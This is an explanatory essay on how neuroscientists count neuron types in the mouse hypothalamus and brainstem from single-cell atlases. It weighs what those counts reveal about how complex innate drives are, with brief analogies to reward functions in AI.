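# Neuron Types in the Hypothalamus and Brainstem as a Measure of How Complex Innate Drives Are

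## The question and the brain regions it concerns

Biologists sort neurons, the cells that carry signals in the brain, into types by their shape, their chemistry and the genes they use. A mouse brain contains thousands of these types. In *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023) found the greatest variety in the midbrain, followed by the hypothalamus, the pons and the medulla, rather than in the cerebral cortex or the cerebellum, which have the most neurons. The four more varied regions lie deep in the brain and regulate hunger, thirst, breathing, sleep, fear and mating.

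The finding bears on how much of its motivation an animal inherits. An animal might inherit only a few simple rewards, such as those for food and warmth, along with a penalty for pain, and acquire the rest through a powerful ability to learn. Game-playing programs can learn a great deal from a simple reward. AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess from a signal of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Alternatively, the inherited machinery might be large and detailed, with separate mechanisms for many different situations. Some inherited behaviour is certainly elaborate. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, cites the burrows of deer mice, which differ greatly in length and complexity between closely related species. Mice raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. They therefore don't learn this from the mother, but they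 could inherit either a programme of digging movements or a liking for a certain kind of burrow.

In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, Chen and Macosko (2026) interpret the variety of neuron types in the deep brain as a sign of large and detailed machinery. Both also worked on the mouse atlas by Langlieb and colleagues.

### Where the regions lie and what they regulate

The nervous system of an embryo starts as a tube. CUNY's textbook chapter *The Brain and Nervous System* describes three swellings that form in the human tube three to four weeks after conception: the forebrain, the midbrain and the hindbrain. The forebrain grows into the cerebrum, which includes the cortex, and into the thalamus and hypothalamus beneath it. The hindbrain grows into the pons, the medulla and the cerebellum. The midbrain, pons and medulla form the brainstem, a stalk that joins the forebrain to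 the spinal cord.

The hypothalamus sits at the base of the forebrain, just above the pituitary gland. In an adult human it takes up about four cubic centimetres, or 0.3 percent of the brain's volume. According to MedlinePlus' *Hypothalamus*, the functions its hormones regulate include body temperature, heart rate, hunger, thirst, sleep, mood, sex drive and the release of hormones from other glands. Some hypothalamic neurons release hormones into the blood, many of them into tiny vessels that lead to the pituitary, which controls glands elsewhere. Others send nerve fibres to the rest of the brain and the spinal cord, and so affect behaviour and the internal organs directly.

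The midbrain forms the top of the brainstem. Its roof includes the superior colliculus, which receives signals from the eyes and responds quickly to movement and threats. Deeper in the midbrain are dopamine neurons, which are important for movement and learning from reward, and the periaqueductal grey, which is involved in freezing, fleeing and suppressing pain. The pons, just below the midbrain, helps adjust breathing, contains neurons that drive the jaw and face, and relays signals about taste and the state of the gut. The medulla, which merges into the spinal cord, generates the rhythm of breathing, regulates heart rate and blood pressure, and coordinates swallowing, coughing and vomiting. Most vital functions involve several of these regions.

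Anatomists divide each region further into distinct clumps of neurons called nuclei. Some nuclei have one main function. The suprachiasmatic nucleus of the hypothalamus, for example, keeps the body's daily rhythm. But the arcuate nucleus, also in the hypothalamus, contains at least a dozen groups of neurons, including groups that control growth hormone, groups that regulate fertility, one that promotes eating and another that suppresses it. These groups are intermingled and can't be told apart with a microscope alone, but they differ in the genes they use.

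### One genome, many kinds of cell

A gene is a stretch of DNA that a cell can copy into RNA, usually as a template for building a protein. Biologists call this copying gene expression. Nearly every cell in an animal carries the same genes. A liver cell differs from a neuron because the two express different genes, and in different amounts. The arcuate neurons that promote eating express the gene for AgRP, a signalling molecule that stimulates feeding. Nearby neurons that suppress eating express a different gene, for a protein that the cell cuts into several signalling molecules, one of which inhibits feeding.

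Such differences arise as the embryo grows. Cells in different places receive different chemical signals, which switch on genes for transcription factors, proteins that attach to DNA and turn other genes up or down. Some of those genes encode more transcription factors, so a cell's early position can start a long series of changes in gene activity. The resulting pattern largely persists for life. Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023), in *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, found traces of this process in the adult mouse brain, where transcription factor genes distinguished neuron types better than the other classes of gene they compared, and combinations of factors defined the types. A new kind of neuron can therefore evolve through a new combination of existing transcription factors, without a new gene.

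The genes a neuron expresses determine much of what it can do, including which hormones it can detect, which chemicals it releases and which surface molecules it displays while forming connections. *Transcription factor codes patterning neuronal groundplans of the cerebrum* (Elkahlah, Lin and colleagues, 2026) traces both the coarse and the fine routes of information through the cerebrum to patterns of transcription factors set during development. The paper draws a parallel between the arthropod cerebrum and the vertebrate hypothalamus, since both regulate motivated behaviour and contain circuits with specialised tasks.

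### Four mechanisms at work in eating

Everyday words such as "instinct" cover several mechanisms that a count of neuron types does not separate. Eating involves four of them.

A homeostatic control loop senses some quantity in the body and corrects it to keep it within a workable range. For eating, that quantity is stored energy. Fat tissue releases the hormone leptin roughly in proportion to its mass, and neurons in the hypothalamus respond to it. When leptin falls, the animal eats more and burns less energy. Li, Butler and colleagues (2026) identified another part of this system in mice, a set of neurons in the paraventricular nucleus of the hypothalamus that reduce feeding through their connections to the parabrachial region of the brainstem. When the researchers silenced these neurons, the mice gained weight.

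Hunger is an innate drive, an inherited mechanism that makes food motivating without prior learning. The control loop uses hunger, but it also makes corrections that don't involve motivation, such as producing less heat. Not every drive belongs to such a loop. Curiosity may well be an innate drive, but it doesn't replenish any obvious store in the body. Drives also differ from goals. Someone planning a trip to the bakery has had to learn what a bakery is and where to find one, but hunger is part of why the plan appeals to them.

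Swallowing food once it is in the mouth is an innate reaction, an inherited response that need not carry any reward. Chen and Macosko describe a circuit in the medulla that activates dozens of head muscles in a precise order, while signals about breathing help keep food out of the airway and other signals carry information about what is in the mouth and stomach. This complexity serves to move food safely and need not make it pleasant.

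A reward function is the rule that converts an animal's situation into the signal that trains it, so that actions leading to a high value become more likely in future. An animal's reward function has more inputs than AlphaZero's, which depends only on the result of the game. A sweet mouthful is very rewarding to a starving mouse but much less so to a full one, and a bitter taste or nausea can make the value negative. Innate drives such as hunger, thirst and pain are the components of this function, and the brain has to weigh them against each other when they conflict.

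A neuron type that helps time a swallow counts the same in an atlas as one that makes food attractive, but only the second directly affects what the animal wants. A region could therefore have many neuron types because it runs many complicated reactions, even if the reward function is fairly short.

### The learning and steering subsystems

The theory behind the detailed view comes from Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher. He divides the brain by whether each part learns its content during the animal's lifetime. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum, produces little of use at first and improves with experience. By his estimate, it makes up more than 90 percent of the human brain's volume. The steering subsystem, essentially the hypothalamus and brainstem, holds mostly inherited circuitry. It reacts to events directly and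 also sends the signals that determine what the learning subsystem learns. In Asterisk, Adam Marblestone illustrates the theory with squirrels and humans. He writes that their learning subsystems have much the same structure, but squirrels learn to bury nuts and humans learn social deception because different signals train them.

The division resembles the popular picture of an old "reptilian" brain with a newer, rational one on top, but Chen and Macosko point out that the common ancestor of all vertebrates already had both subsystems. They also assign compassion and social bonding to the steering side, along with base urges.

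Vision shows most clearly why Byrnes expects two separate systems. A dark shape that expands overhead often means a diving bird, and mice defend themselves against such shapes without training. The superior colliculus has largely innate detectors, which development can wire to the same escape circuit in every mouse. The visual cortex may also come to represent expanding shapes, but which of its neurons do so depends on what the mouse has seen, so no inherited rule can pick them out in advance and connect them to that circuit.

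Byrnes describes the content of the steering subsystem with a term from software engineering, "business logic". Programmers use it for the parts of a program that implement particular real-world requirements, as opposed to general-purpose machinery such as memory management. In tax software, the business logic includes the list of forms that a filer in California must attach. Nobody can derive that list from a general principle, so a programmer has to write it in. A biological counterpart might be a rule that near-starvation produces hunger, raises the reward for eating, lowers the sex drive and increases tolerance of pain. Chen and Macosko adopt the comparison and extend it to changes over a lifetime. Puberty, weight gain and a rise in social rank all alter the strength of innate drives, which they liken to updating a program's variables without changing its code. The comparison illustrates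 what detailed inherited machinery would look like, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how many such rules an animal has.

Byrnes also gives the steering subsystem several tasks besides reward. It carries out some behaviours by itself, particularly those that an animal needs from birth or must never get wrong. It may direct a newborn's attention to faces and speech. It also sends error signals and other settings to particular parts of the learning subsystem, and may help establish their architecture. Chen and Macosko, less carefully, call the steering subsystem the organism's reward function, although their own example of swallowing does not fit that description.

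Researchers also disagree about the border. Chen and Macosko, who credit Byrnes with inspiring the concept, add the pallidum to the steering side. The pallidum is a group of nuclei deep in the cerebrum, next to the striatum. They put the thalamus on neither side, though they count it among the deep regions with the most diverse neurons. Yao and colleagues arrived at a comparable split from their own atlas. They hypothesise that the lower part of the brain, including the hypothalamus, the brainstem and part of the pallidum, mainly handles survival functions such as feeding and reproduction, while the upper part, in which they include the thalamus, handles adaptation and cognition. Their proposal concerns survival in general and does not depend on any theory of reward. Marblestone, though sympathetic to Byrnes, calls Byrnes's theory far from validated in its details.

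### The genomic bottleneck

Whatever an animal inherits has to pass through its genome, and a mammal's genome is much too small to list the connections of its brain one by one. Zador named this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. A worm with 302 neurons could inherit a complete wiring diagram, but mammals must instead inherit rules for wiring, which development turns into circuits. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) compares this process to uncompressing a file. The growing tissue also organises itself to some extent, which *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) treats as a source of information in addition to the genetic blueprint. Very short rules can produce very large networks. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) give the example of connecting each neuron to its four nearest neighbours, which yields a grid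 of any size. But they add that such repeating patterns cannot by themselves hold specialised knowledge, such as a rat's innate fear of the smell of a fox. A circuit for that fear has to link particular neurons to particular others, and an inherited rule can do so only if something distinguishes those neurons. The molecules on a neuron's surface can do this, and they depend on the genes it expresses.

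## What a neuron type is and how types are counted

Researchers who build brain atlases classify neurons by their transcriptome, the full set of RNA copies of genes in a cell. A neuron type, in this sense, is a group of neurons with a shared pattern of gene expression that differs from that of other neurons. The finest groups in an atlas are called clusters. A computer program finds them in a very large table of RNA measurements, and the analyst's choices at every step affect how many it finds.

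### From tissue to clusters

To separate the cells, Yao and colleagues cut up the brains of 317 mice, softened the pieces with an enzyme and drew them through progressively narrower glass pipettes. Some neurons survive this poorly, especially large ones such as the Purkinje cells of the cerebellum and the big motor neurons of the midbrain and hindbrain. Langlieb and colleagues froze the tissue and extracted only the cell nuclei, the compartments that hold each cell's DNA (unrelated to the brain nuclei that anatomists describe). Littleton, Tadross and Yeo (2025) point out in *From identity to function*, a review of hypothalamus research, that separating whole cells can trigger a stress response that changes their gene expression. Nuclei are less prone to this, but usually yield fewer detectable genes.

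The next step is single-cell RNA sequencing, in which a machine encloses each cell or nucleus in a droplet and attaches a barcode, a short identifying sequence, to its RNA. Researchers can then sequence the RNA of thousands of cells together and use the barcodes to trace each molecule to its cell. The result is a table with a row for each cell, a column for each gene and a count of RNA molecules in each box. Many boxes contain a zero even though the neuron normally uses that gene. *Cell types as species* (2022) explains that the method misses many molecules and that genes make RNA in bursts, so a gene may be silent at the moment of capture. No single cell therefore shows its type's full pattern of gene activity, and analysts have to pool similar cells.

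Some rows are unusable, for example because they come from a dying cell, or from two cells that shared a droplet and look like a new type with features of both. Yao and colleagues removed most neurons with fewer than 2,000 detected genes, along with cells that failed other quality tests. These filters removed 43 percent of the cells processed with the newer of two sequencing kits and 29 percent of those processed with the older one. Filters this strict can eliminate a fragile type, but loosening them lets in false types. Even after filtering, the team identified more than 1,100 clusters as debris or merged cells.

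The analyst then reduces the number of dimensions, because groups are hard to find in a table with thousands of columns. This usually means keeping the genes that vary most between cells and combining them into a smaller set of measures. Genes that distinguish cortex from hypothalamus may not distinguish two neighbouring hypothalamic types, so Langlieb and colleagues selected genes again each time they divided a group.

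With these measures the program builds a similarity graph. It links each cell to those most like it, the nearest 50 in Langlieb and colleagues' case, and weights each link by how many neighbours the two cells have in common. If A and B are the sets of neighbours of two cells, the weight is

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of neighbours that they share divided by the number that belong to either. Two cells with 50 neighbours each, 25 of them in common, have a weight of 25/75, or one third.

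A clustering algorithm then looks for groups of cells with many strong links inside the group and few to cells outside it. A setting called the resolution determines how dense a group has to be, and raising it produces more, smaller groups. Langlieb and colleagues started with a resolution low enough that all the cells formed one group. They raised it until at least two groups appeared, with the largest no more than 20 times the size of the second largest. They then repeated the procedure inside each group, and inside the groups that this produced.

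Such a process could go on splitting cells over trivial differences, so the analyst needs a rule for when to stop or merge. Yao and colleagues required any two clusters to differ in at least eight genes that were largely on in one and largely off in the other. With the newer kit, a gene qualified only if at least half the cells in one cluster expressed it and the share in the other was more than 70 percent lower. If 50 percent of the cells in one cluster expressed the gene, for example, fewer than 15 percent could in the other. The gene's average RNA level also had to differ more than twofold. Langlieb and colleagues required each cluster to have three marker genes distinguishing it from the other, and compared only clusters that had split from the same parent.

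| | Yao and colleagues | Langlieb and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Almost entirely whole cells | Nuclei |
| Profiles kept | About 4.0 million | About 4.4 million |
| Genes needed to separate clusters | At least 8, between any two clusters | At least 3 in each direction, between sibling clusters |
| Finest level | 5,322 clusters | 4,998 clusters |
| Coarser levels | 1,201 supertypes, 338 subclasses, 34 classes | 223 metaclusters of neurons |

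The two totals are close, which is reassuring about the methods of isolating and sequencing cells. Their agreement is weaker evidence that the number itself is natural, because the two counting rules are similar. Requiring three genes in each direction means requiring six in total, which is close to eight.

Yao and colleagues loosened their rule for one part of the data. Some hindbrain clusters seemed to mix several kinds of neuron, so the team divided them again, along with a class of non-neuronal cells, using a threshold of 80 points instead of 150. (Each gene can contribute up to 20 points.) This raised the total from 5,200 to 5,291, and 31 clusters from a small set of nuclei brought it to 5,322. The team had good reasons for the lower threshold, since hindbrain neurons differ from each other more subtly than neurons elsewhere, and the new clusters occupied distinct places in spatial transcriptomics,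 which measures gene expression in tissue slices while preserving each cell's position. But part of the brainstem, whose diversity is in question, was therefore divided under a looser rule than the cortex.

### Which level is "the number of types"

One atlas of the mouse brain divides its cells into 34, 338, 1,201 or 5,322 types, depending on the level of classification. All four counts include some non-neuronal types. Yao and colleagues formed the upper levels by grouping clusters with similar average expression of 534 transcription factor genes. One resolution setting gave 48 groups and a higher one gave 240. They then inspected these groups on maps of the brain, split some and merged others by hand, and arrived at 34 classes and 338 subclasses.

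They compare the hierarchy to the classification of living things and treat each cluster as a type, much like a species. But they warn that some clusters may not be true types. The coarser levels are easier to reproduce. Using a panel of 500 genes chosen for work on tissue slices, a program assigned cells to the right subclass 97.2 percent of the time and to the right cluster 76.6 percent of the time. Part of that gap comes from the panel, which the team designed mainly to identify subclasses.

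Counting at a coarse level misses some differences, though. Neurons that release modulatory chemicals such as dopamine or serotonin often share a subclass with closely related neurons that release only a fast excitatory or inhibitory transmitter. The two kinds have different effects on the cells they contact, but they add only one to a count of subclasses.

The number of types in an atlas of the hypothalamus can depend heavily on the level at which cells are grouped. Littleton and colleagues describe one atlas each for mouse, human and macaque, all built from roughly 400,000 to 470,000 cells. The mouse atlas has 465 clusters and the human one 452, but the macaque atlas has only 48 groups of neurons. The macaque figure leaves out non-neuronal cells, but these usually account for few clusters. Macaques are unlikely to have only a tenth as many hypothalamic types as mice or humans, so most of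 the gap probably comes from how finely each team divided its data. Counts also change with time and effort. *Identity crisis* (Yang, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of excitatory types in the mouse visual cortex rose from 19 to 33 between 2016 and 2018.

Neurons could be divided into as few as three types (sensory neurons, interneurons and projection neurons) or so finely that every neuron is its own type. The Transmitter's *Welcome to the second single-cell revolution*, an essay on the new atlases, describes choosing the right level between these extremes as an unsolved problem. One approach is to look for the level at which other properties of the neurons, such as shape, connections and activity, change along with gene expression.

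### The retina as a benchmark

In the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, these properties agree unusually well. Most mammals have around 130 types of retinal neuron. In *Eyewire II*, Ströh, Ebert and colleagues (2026) imaged nearly a square millimetre of mouse retina with an electron microscope, in slices about 40 nanometres thick, and reconstructed the neurons inside it. Their program then sorted bipolar cells, which carry signals from the light receptors to deeper layers, by shape alone. It recovered all 15 types that biologists had previously described and assigned a type to 95 percent of the candidate cells. Human experts had supplied labels while the method was being developed, so the program did not find these types independently.

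Cell types in the retina can be checked separately, however, because bipolar cells of one type are evenly spaced and cover the retina like tiles, with little overlap. If an analyst lumps two types together, their cells will often sit side by side, and if the analyst splits one type in two, each half will leave gaps. Ströh and colleagues found very few violations of this pattern among the 15 types.

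Before slicing the retina, the researchers had also recorded how nearly 400 of its cells responded to patterns of light, including films of natural scenes. Responses were consistent within many types of ganglion cell, the retina's output neurons. Where they varied, the likely causes included the cell's position relative to the stimulus and how much light that patch of retina had recently received. One well-known interneuron, the A17 amacrine cell, still fell into two clusters that differ mainly in the spread of their branches, and the researchers did not decide whether these are two types or one variable type.

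Anatomy and gene expression also match well in the worm *C. elegans*. Shainer, Kappel and colleagues (2025) note in *Transcriptomic neuron types vary topographically in function and morphology* that each of the worm's 118 anatomically distinct neuron types expresses its own combination of transcription factors. So the concept of a neuron type can work very well. But neurons in the hypothalamus are not known to tile, and researchers who study them have no comparably simple test of whether they have split their clusters too finely.

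### Variation without a clear boundary

Clustering works best when cells fall into separate groups, but many cells in the mouse motor cortex don't. *Phenotypic variation of transcriptomic cell types in mouse motor cortex* (2020) reports results from Patch-seq, which measures the electrical behaviour, shape and gene expression of the same neuron. Broad families of neurons were mostly well separated. Within a family, though, gene expression changed gradually from cell to cell, and electrical behaviour and shape tended to change with it. The researchers suggest that the tree of cortical types looks more like a banana tree, with a few large leaves, than an olive tree, with many small ones.

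A clustering program will still divide a large group of cells that vary continuously. Requiring clusters to differ in eight genes only partly prevents this, because neighbouring stretches of a long gradient can differ in that many genes on average even with no gap between them. The number of clusters then depends on how long the gradient is and how strict the rule is. *Transcriptional and morphological profiling of parvalbumin interneuron subpopulations in the mouse hippocampus* (2021) adds that clusters may split or merge depending on the number of cells sampled, the number of genes detected and the estimate of noise.

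This matters particularly for the deep brain, because in Yao and colleagues' atlas the lower part of the brain has more neuron types than the upper part, but they are more closely related to each other. Counting types gives each cluster the same weight, however little it differs from the others. Some of the deep brain's diversity could therefore be graded variation that the program has divided into separate types. The motor cortex results show that this is a real possibility, but they cannot settle it, since neurons elsewhere may vary differently.

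### One type in two states

A neuron's transcriptome also changes with what the neuron is doing. Biologists usually reserve "type" for a lasting identity and "state" for a temporary condition, a distinction that *From Cell States to Cell Fates* (2022) draws for developing neurons. In *A subpopulation of agouti-related peptide neurons* (2022), about 53 percent of AgRP neurons, which promote eating, expressed c-Fos in mice on restricted food. Neurons switch on this gene after strong activity. An analyst who gave such genes enough weight could mistake the active and quiet AgRP neurons of a hungry mouse for two types.

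How often this happens is uncertain. Some evidence suggests that clusters can stay stable through large changes of state. The macaque atlas that Littleton and colleagues describe included three healthy monkeys, three obese ones and two with diabetes. Both conditions changed gene expression in many hypothalamic neurons, but the proportions of the neuronal subtypes stayed largely the same. However, eight animals are a small sample, and the atlas has only 48 neuronal groups. Finer clusters rest on smaller differences, so they are probably easier to disturb. *A Closer Look at Corticothalamic "Loops"* (2021) describes an experiment in which removing some of a mouse's whiskers changed gene expression unevenly among cortical neurons of the same subtype.

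Yang and colleagues grew cortical neurons from newborn mice in a dish for 14 days, then used eight computer methods to match them to neurons from intact brains. In the comparison with 14-day-old mice, 80 percent of the cultured neurons fell into groups that most of the methods gave the same label, and all the major subclasses were still present. But cells within a subclass had become more varied, the methods agreed less on fine types than on subclasses, and some neurons could not be confidently matched to any known group. The cultured cells also gave poorer sequencing data, which could account for part of this.

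Hormones can alter the state of a circuit for weeks. Virgin female mice may accept a male as a mate, but nursing mothers attack him. Liu, Kim and Zeng (2022), in *Make war not love*, identified two types of oestrogen-sensitive neuron in the ventromedial hypothalamus and traced the switch to a change in their relative activity. The behaviour therefore changed greatly while the two types stayed the same. Sex also complicates the count, because some clusters in Yao and colleagues' atlas contain neurons mostly from males or mostly from females. An atlas that pools both sexes may therefore list more types than any one mouse has.

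Analysts can reduce the risk of mistaking a temporary state for a cell type. Before clustering zebrafish cells, Shainer and colleagues excluded 43 genes that respond quickly to activity or handling. Yao and colleagues collected mouse neurons in both the light and dark phases of the day, and half of their clusters contained cells from at least 14 mice, so those clusters are unlikely to reflect one animal's temporary state. But all their mice were young adults with free access to food, so the atlas can't show whether starvation, pregnancy or old age would change some of the boundaries between clusters.

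### When genes, connections and activity disagree

Graded variation and temporary states can make a count too high, but other cases suggest that it can also be too low. In the fruit fly's optic lobe, which processes vision, one study of gene expression found 172 types. *Neuronal parts list and wiring diagram for a visual system* (2024) later sorted the neurons by their connections and found more than 700. Many types from the two lists match well. The exceptions include eight types of motion-sensing neuron, known as T4 and T5 cells, which look like a single type in the gene expression of adult flies but are distinct earlier in development.

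Shainer and colleagues describe a mechanism that can produce such cases. The genes for some of the surface molecules that guide a growing neuron's wiring can switch off once its connections form. An atlas of adult brains may therefore miss some of the differences that guided the wiring, which are the ones that matter for judging how much of a circuit an animal inherits.

Their own experiment was on the zebrafish tectum, the counterpart of the mammalian superior colliculus in the midbrain. They sequenced 45,766 cells and found 66 transcriptomic types of neuron. In other fish, they recorded how tectal neurons responded to moving dots, gratings, changes in brightness and an expanding dark disc, then stained the tissue for marker genes. This gave them both the responses and the transcriptomic type of 1,304 neurons. They sorted the responses into 17 kinds, none of which was exclusive to one transcriptomic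 type. For six of the nine types they tested, neurons of the same type responded more alike than neurons of different types, but the overlap was large. A program that predicted a neuron's type from its responses was right about 19 percent of the time.

Much of the variation within a type was related to a neuron's position in the tectum. In two traced types, neurons near the front tended to have only local branches, while those near the back tended to send fibres to other regions. Position reflects both when a neuron was born and where it grew, so neurons with similar gene activity may have been exposed to different signals and potential partners. At least in this midbrain region, a count of 66 types understates how varied the neurons are.

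Majeed, Rue and colleagues (2026), in *Selective collateralization of transcriptomically distinct neurons organizes visual-stream output from the primary visual cortex*, measured 104 genes and traced the outgoing fibres of 1,448 neurons in mice, with more mixed results. A neuron's position explained up to about 20 percent of the variation in whether it reached a given target, and gene expression explained at most about 5 percent. But many neurons reach several targets, and the combinations of targets formed three pathways that position could not explain. In one subclass, fine transcriptomic types differed in how often they projected through each pathway. Merging all the fine clusters would therefore also be a mistake, because a split that looks arbitrary by one measure can matter by another. The sample came from only two mice and included too few neurons in some subclasses to rule out similar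 patterns there.

Other studies of the cortex also find that a neuron's gene expression matches its targets and shape only loosely. *High-throughput mapping of single-neuron projection and molecular features by retrograde barcoded labeling* (2024) found that each type in the mouse prefrontal cortex sent fibres to several targets, and each target received fibres from several types. *CAJAL enables analysis and integration of single-cell morphological data using metric geometry* (2023) reports one class of motor cortex neurons whose dendrites, the branches that receive signals, vary widely without matching variation in gene expression.

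Evidence from the hypothalamus is thinner and mixed. *Brain-wide correspondence of neuronal epigenomics and distant projections* (2023) sorted neurons by chemical marks on their DNA that affect gene expression, and found that some hypothalamic clusters favoured particular targets. But it also cites an earlier study of the ventromedial hypothalamus that found no clear relationship between a neuron's cluster, the behaviour that activated it and where its fibres went. AgRP neurons share a defining gene, yet only about 28 percent appeared to send fibres to the median eminence, at the base of the hypothalamus. *Functionally distinct POMC-expressing neuron subpopulations in hypothalamus revealed by intersectional targeting* (2021) describes the opposite case, in which two groups of appetite-suppressing neurons have different hormone receptors and functions but send fibres to similar places, so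 sorting them by target alone would have merged them.

### Proposals for a better definition

Some researchers would define neuron types without sharp boundaries. *A community-based transcriptomics classification and nomenclature of neocortical cell types* (2020) proposes a working definition that is hierarchical and probabilistic. A neuron could then belong firmly to a broad class but only with some probability to a fine type, which suits graded variation much better than forcing each neuron into one type. This definition would also give a set of totals, each with its own degree of confidence, instead of a single total.

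Others want to use more kinds of evidence to define types. In a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, researchers used connections to help identify types that they could hardly tell apart by shape, and *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (2025) reports the first links between those types and transcriptomic ones. The Transmitter's *From genes to dynamics* argues for defining a type partly by how it takes part in the activity of a whole population, because genetically defined types rarely have one fixed role. Such a definition may help explain what a circuit does, but it is less suited to measuring what an animal inherits, since activity also depends on experience and the current task.

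Shainer and colleagues keep the transcriptomic type as the basic unit but would subdivide it by position and development. This could add many types without adding as many inherited instructions. If the same genetic programme produces a local interneuron at the front of the tectum and a long-range neuron at the back, the genome must encode some way for cells to respond to their surroundings, but not a separate programme for each kind of neuron.

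## Where in the brain the types are found

Three atlases of the whole mouse brain appeared together in December 2023. Each shows more neuron types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain than in the cortex, striatum or cerebellum, even though the cerebellum alone holds more than half of the animal's neurons. (Atlases often group the pons and medulla as the hindbrain and treat the cerebellum separately.)

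### The three atlases

Yao and colleagues profiled about 7 million cells, roughly 5 percent of those in a mouse brain. Sequencing requires taking the tissue apart, so it shows only roughly where each cell came from. To recover exact positions, the team used MERFISH, a microscope method that makes the RNA of chosen genes light up in slices of tissue. They imaged 500 genes in 59 slices of one male brain, then assigned each of about 4.3 million cells to the sequenced cluster it most resembled.

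*Molecularly defined and spatially resolved cell atlas of the whole mouse brain* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied the same method on a larger scale, measuring more than 1,100 genes in 245 slices from four mice and imaging about 10 million cells. Its clusters came from Yao and colleagues, several of whom also worked on this atlas, so it provides a check on where the types lie but not a second count of them. It located 5,275 of the 5,322 clusters, and each subclass occupied largely the same regions in the two sets of slices. About a quarter of the imaged cells matched no cluster confidently enough to use.

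The second count comes from Langlieb and colleagues, who sampled 92 places in the brains of 55 mice. They mapped their clusters with Slide-seq, in which a slice of tissue is laid on a sheet of barcoded beads whose positions are known. Each bead is 10 micrometres wide and collects the RNA above it. A bead can pick up RNA from more than one cell, so a program works out which clusters contributed. Using 101 slices from one half of a female mouse's brain, the program placed 1,937 of the 4,998 clusters, so the team's comparison of regions is based on only about 39% of them.

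The two counts are close in total but not for every kind of neuron. Yao and colleagues found 67 clusters of dopamine neurons, 48 that release acetylcholine and 20 that release serotonin. Langlieb and colleagues found 13, 102 and 25, respectively. Part of the gap probably comes from different rules for deciding what a neuron releases. Langlieb and colleagues called a cluster dopaminergic if at least 35 percent of its nuclei expressed one gene, while Yao and colleagues considered several genes together. Even so, a fivefold difference for dopamine neurons, which are well studied, is a reason not to rely on the count for any small group of neurons.

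Few types express a gene that no other type does. Langlieb and colleagues therefore searched for the smallest set of genes that would distinguish each cluster from all the others. They treated this as a set cover problem, in which each gene rules out some of the other clusters and the chosen genes must together rule out all of them. They found such a set for 93 percent of clusters, with a median of three genes. When they searched each region separately, there were fewer clusters to exclude, and one or two genes were enough for twice as many types. Many of the selected genes encode transcription factors, receptors or neuropeptides, which are small protein-like molecules that neurons use as signals.

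### Counts by region

Yao and colleagues sorted their neuronal clusters into six families that mostly follow the brain's regions. The table shows how many types each family contains and how many cells in the atlas the team used to identify them. These cell counts don't measure how many neurons each family has in the brain.

| Family of neurons | Subclasses | Clusters | Cells in the atlas | Cells per cluster |
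|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excitatory: cortex, hippocampus and olfactory areas | 38 | 517 | 1,495,000 | 2,900 |
| Inhibitory: cortex, striatum, pallidum, septum and olfactory bulb, with some from the front of the hypothalamus | 52 | 1,051 | 611,000 | 580 |
| Hypothalamus and extended amygdala | 73 | 1,404 | 295,000 | 210 |
| Excitatory: thalamus and habenula | 10 | 148 | 126,000 | 850 |
| Excitatory, serotonin and dopamine: midbrain, pons and medulla | 84 | 1,431 | 180,000 | 130 |
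| Inhibitory: midbrain, pons, medulla and cerebellum | 75 | 1,040 | 186,000 | 180 |

The rows add up to more than the atlas's 5,205 neuronal clusters because some neurons at the front of the hypothalamus closely resemble neurons in the pallidum and belong to two families. The table omits the granule cells of the cerebellum, which the team grouped with non-neuronal cells and immature neurons.

The two families from the midbrain and hindbrain contain nearly half of all neuronal clusters but only about an eighth of the cells in the table. A few of those clusters are cerebellar. Among the excitatory subclasses, 37 belong to the midbrain, 26 to the medulla and 18 to the pons. The cortex, hippocampus and olfactory areas together have 4 to 15 times the volume of any other major structure but only about as many clusters as the striatum and pallidum.

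Langlieb and colleagues instead counted how many types it takes to account for 95 percent of the beads that the program had confidently matched in each fine structure, such as a single nucleus. This threshold keeps a few stray cells from inflating the count. They then averaged these counts over the structures in each region, and the midbrain ranked first. The most varied structures included the periaqueductal grey and the reticular nucleus in the midbrain, the lateral hypothalamic area, and the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, which belongs to the pallidum.

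Clusters in the cortex, striatum and cerebellum tend to be spread over wide areas, and neighbouring areas share many of their types. Clusters in the hypothalamus and brainstem are usually smaller and confined to one spot. Langlieb and colleagues confidently placed 60 percent of their mapped clusters in three or fewer fine structures. The pons and medulla shared more types with each other than other pairs of regions did.

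In the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, local specialisation is strongest among projection neurons, which send fibres to other regions. Purkinje cells, the projection neurons of the cerebellar cortex, do not closely resemble any neurons elsewhere, but the interneurons around them resemble neurons in parts of the brainstem. Langlieb and colleagues could not extend this comparison to the hypothalamus or most of the brainstem, because researchers don't yet know which neuron types in those regions are projection neurons.

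About 81 percent of all clusters in Langlieb and colleagues' atlas express at least one neuropeptide. Hypothalamic neurons are no more likely to do so than others, even though the hypothalamus is known for its neuropeptides. The hypothalamus, pallidum and midbrain are unusual in having neuropeptides that very few neurons make, such as oxytocin and vasopressin.

Atlases of the hypothalamus alone have far fewer clusters. The mouse HypoMap (2022) divides 384,925 cells into 465 clusters, and the human HYPOMAP (2025) divides 433,369 cells into 452, some of them non-neuronal. Yao and colleagues' family for the hypothalamus and extended amygdala has three times as many clusters as the mouse HypoMap, from fewer cells. Some of the extra clusters come from the extended amygdala, but many probably come from dividing the cells more finely.

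Siletti and colleagues sampled 100 locations across the whole human brain for their 2023 atlas. The Allen Institute's *Whole Human Brain 10x RNA-seq clustering analysis and annotation* lists 31 superclusters, 461 clusters and 3,313 subclusters. The subclusters are most comparable to the clusters in the mouse atlases, since both are the finest level. A hundred samples cover a human brain far more thinly than 92 cover a mouse brain, so the lower human total does not mean that people have fewer types.

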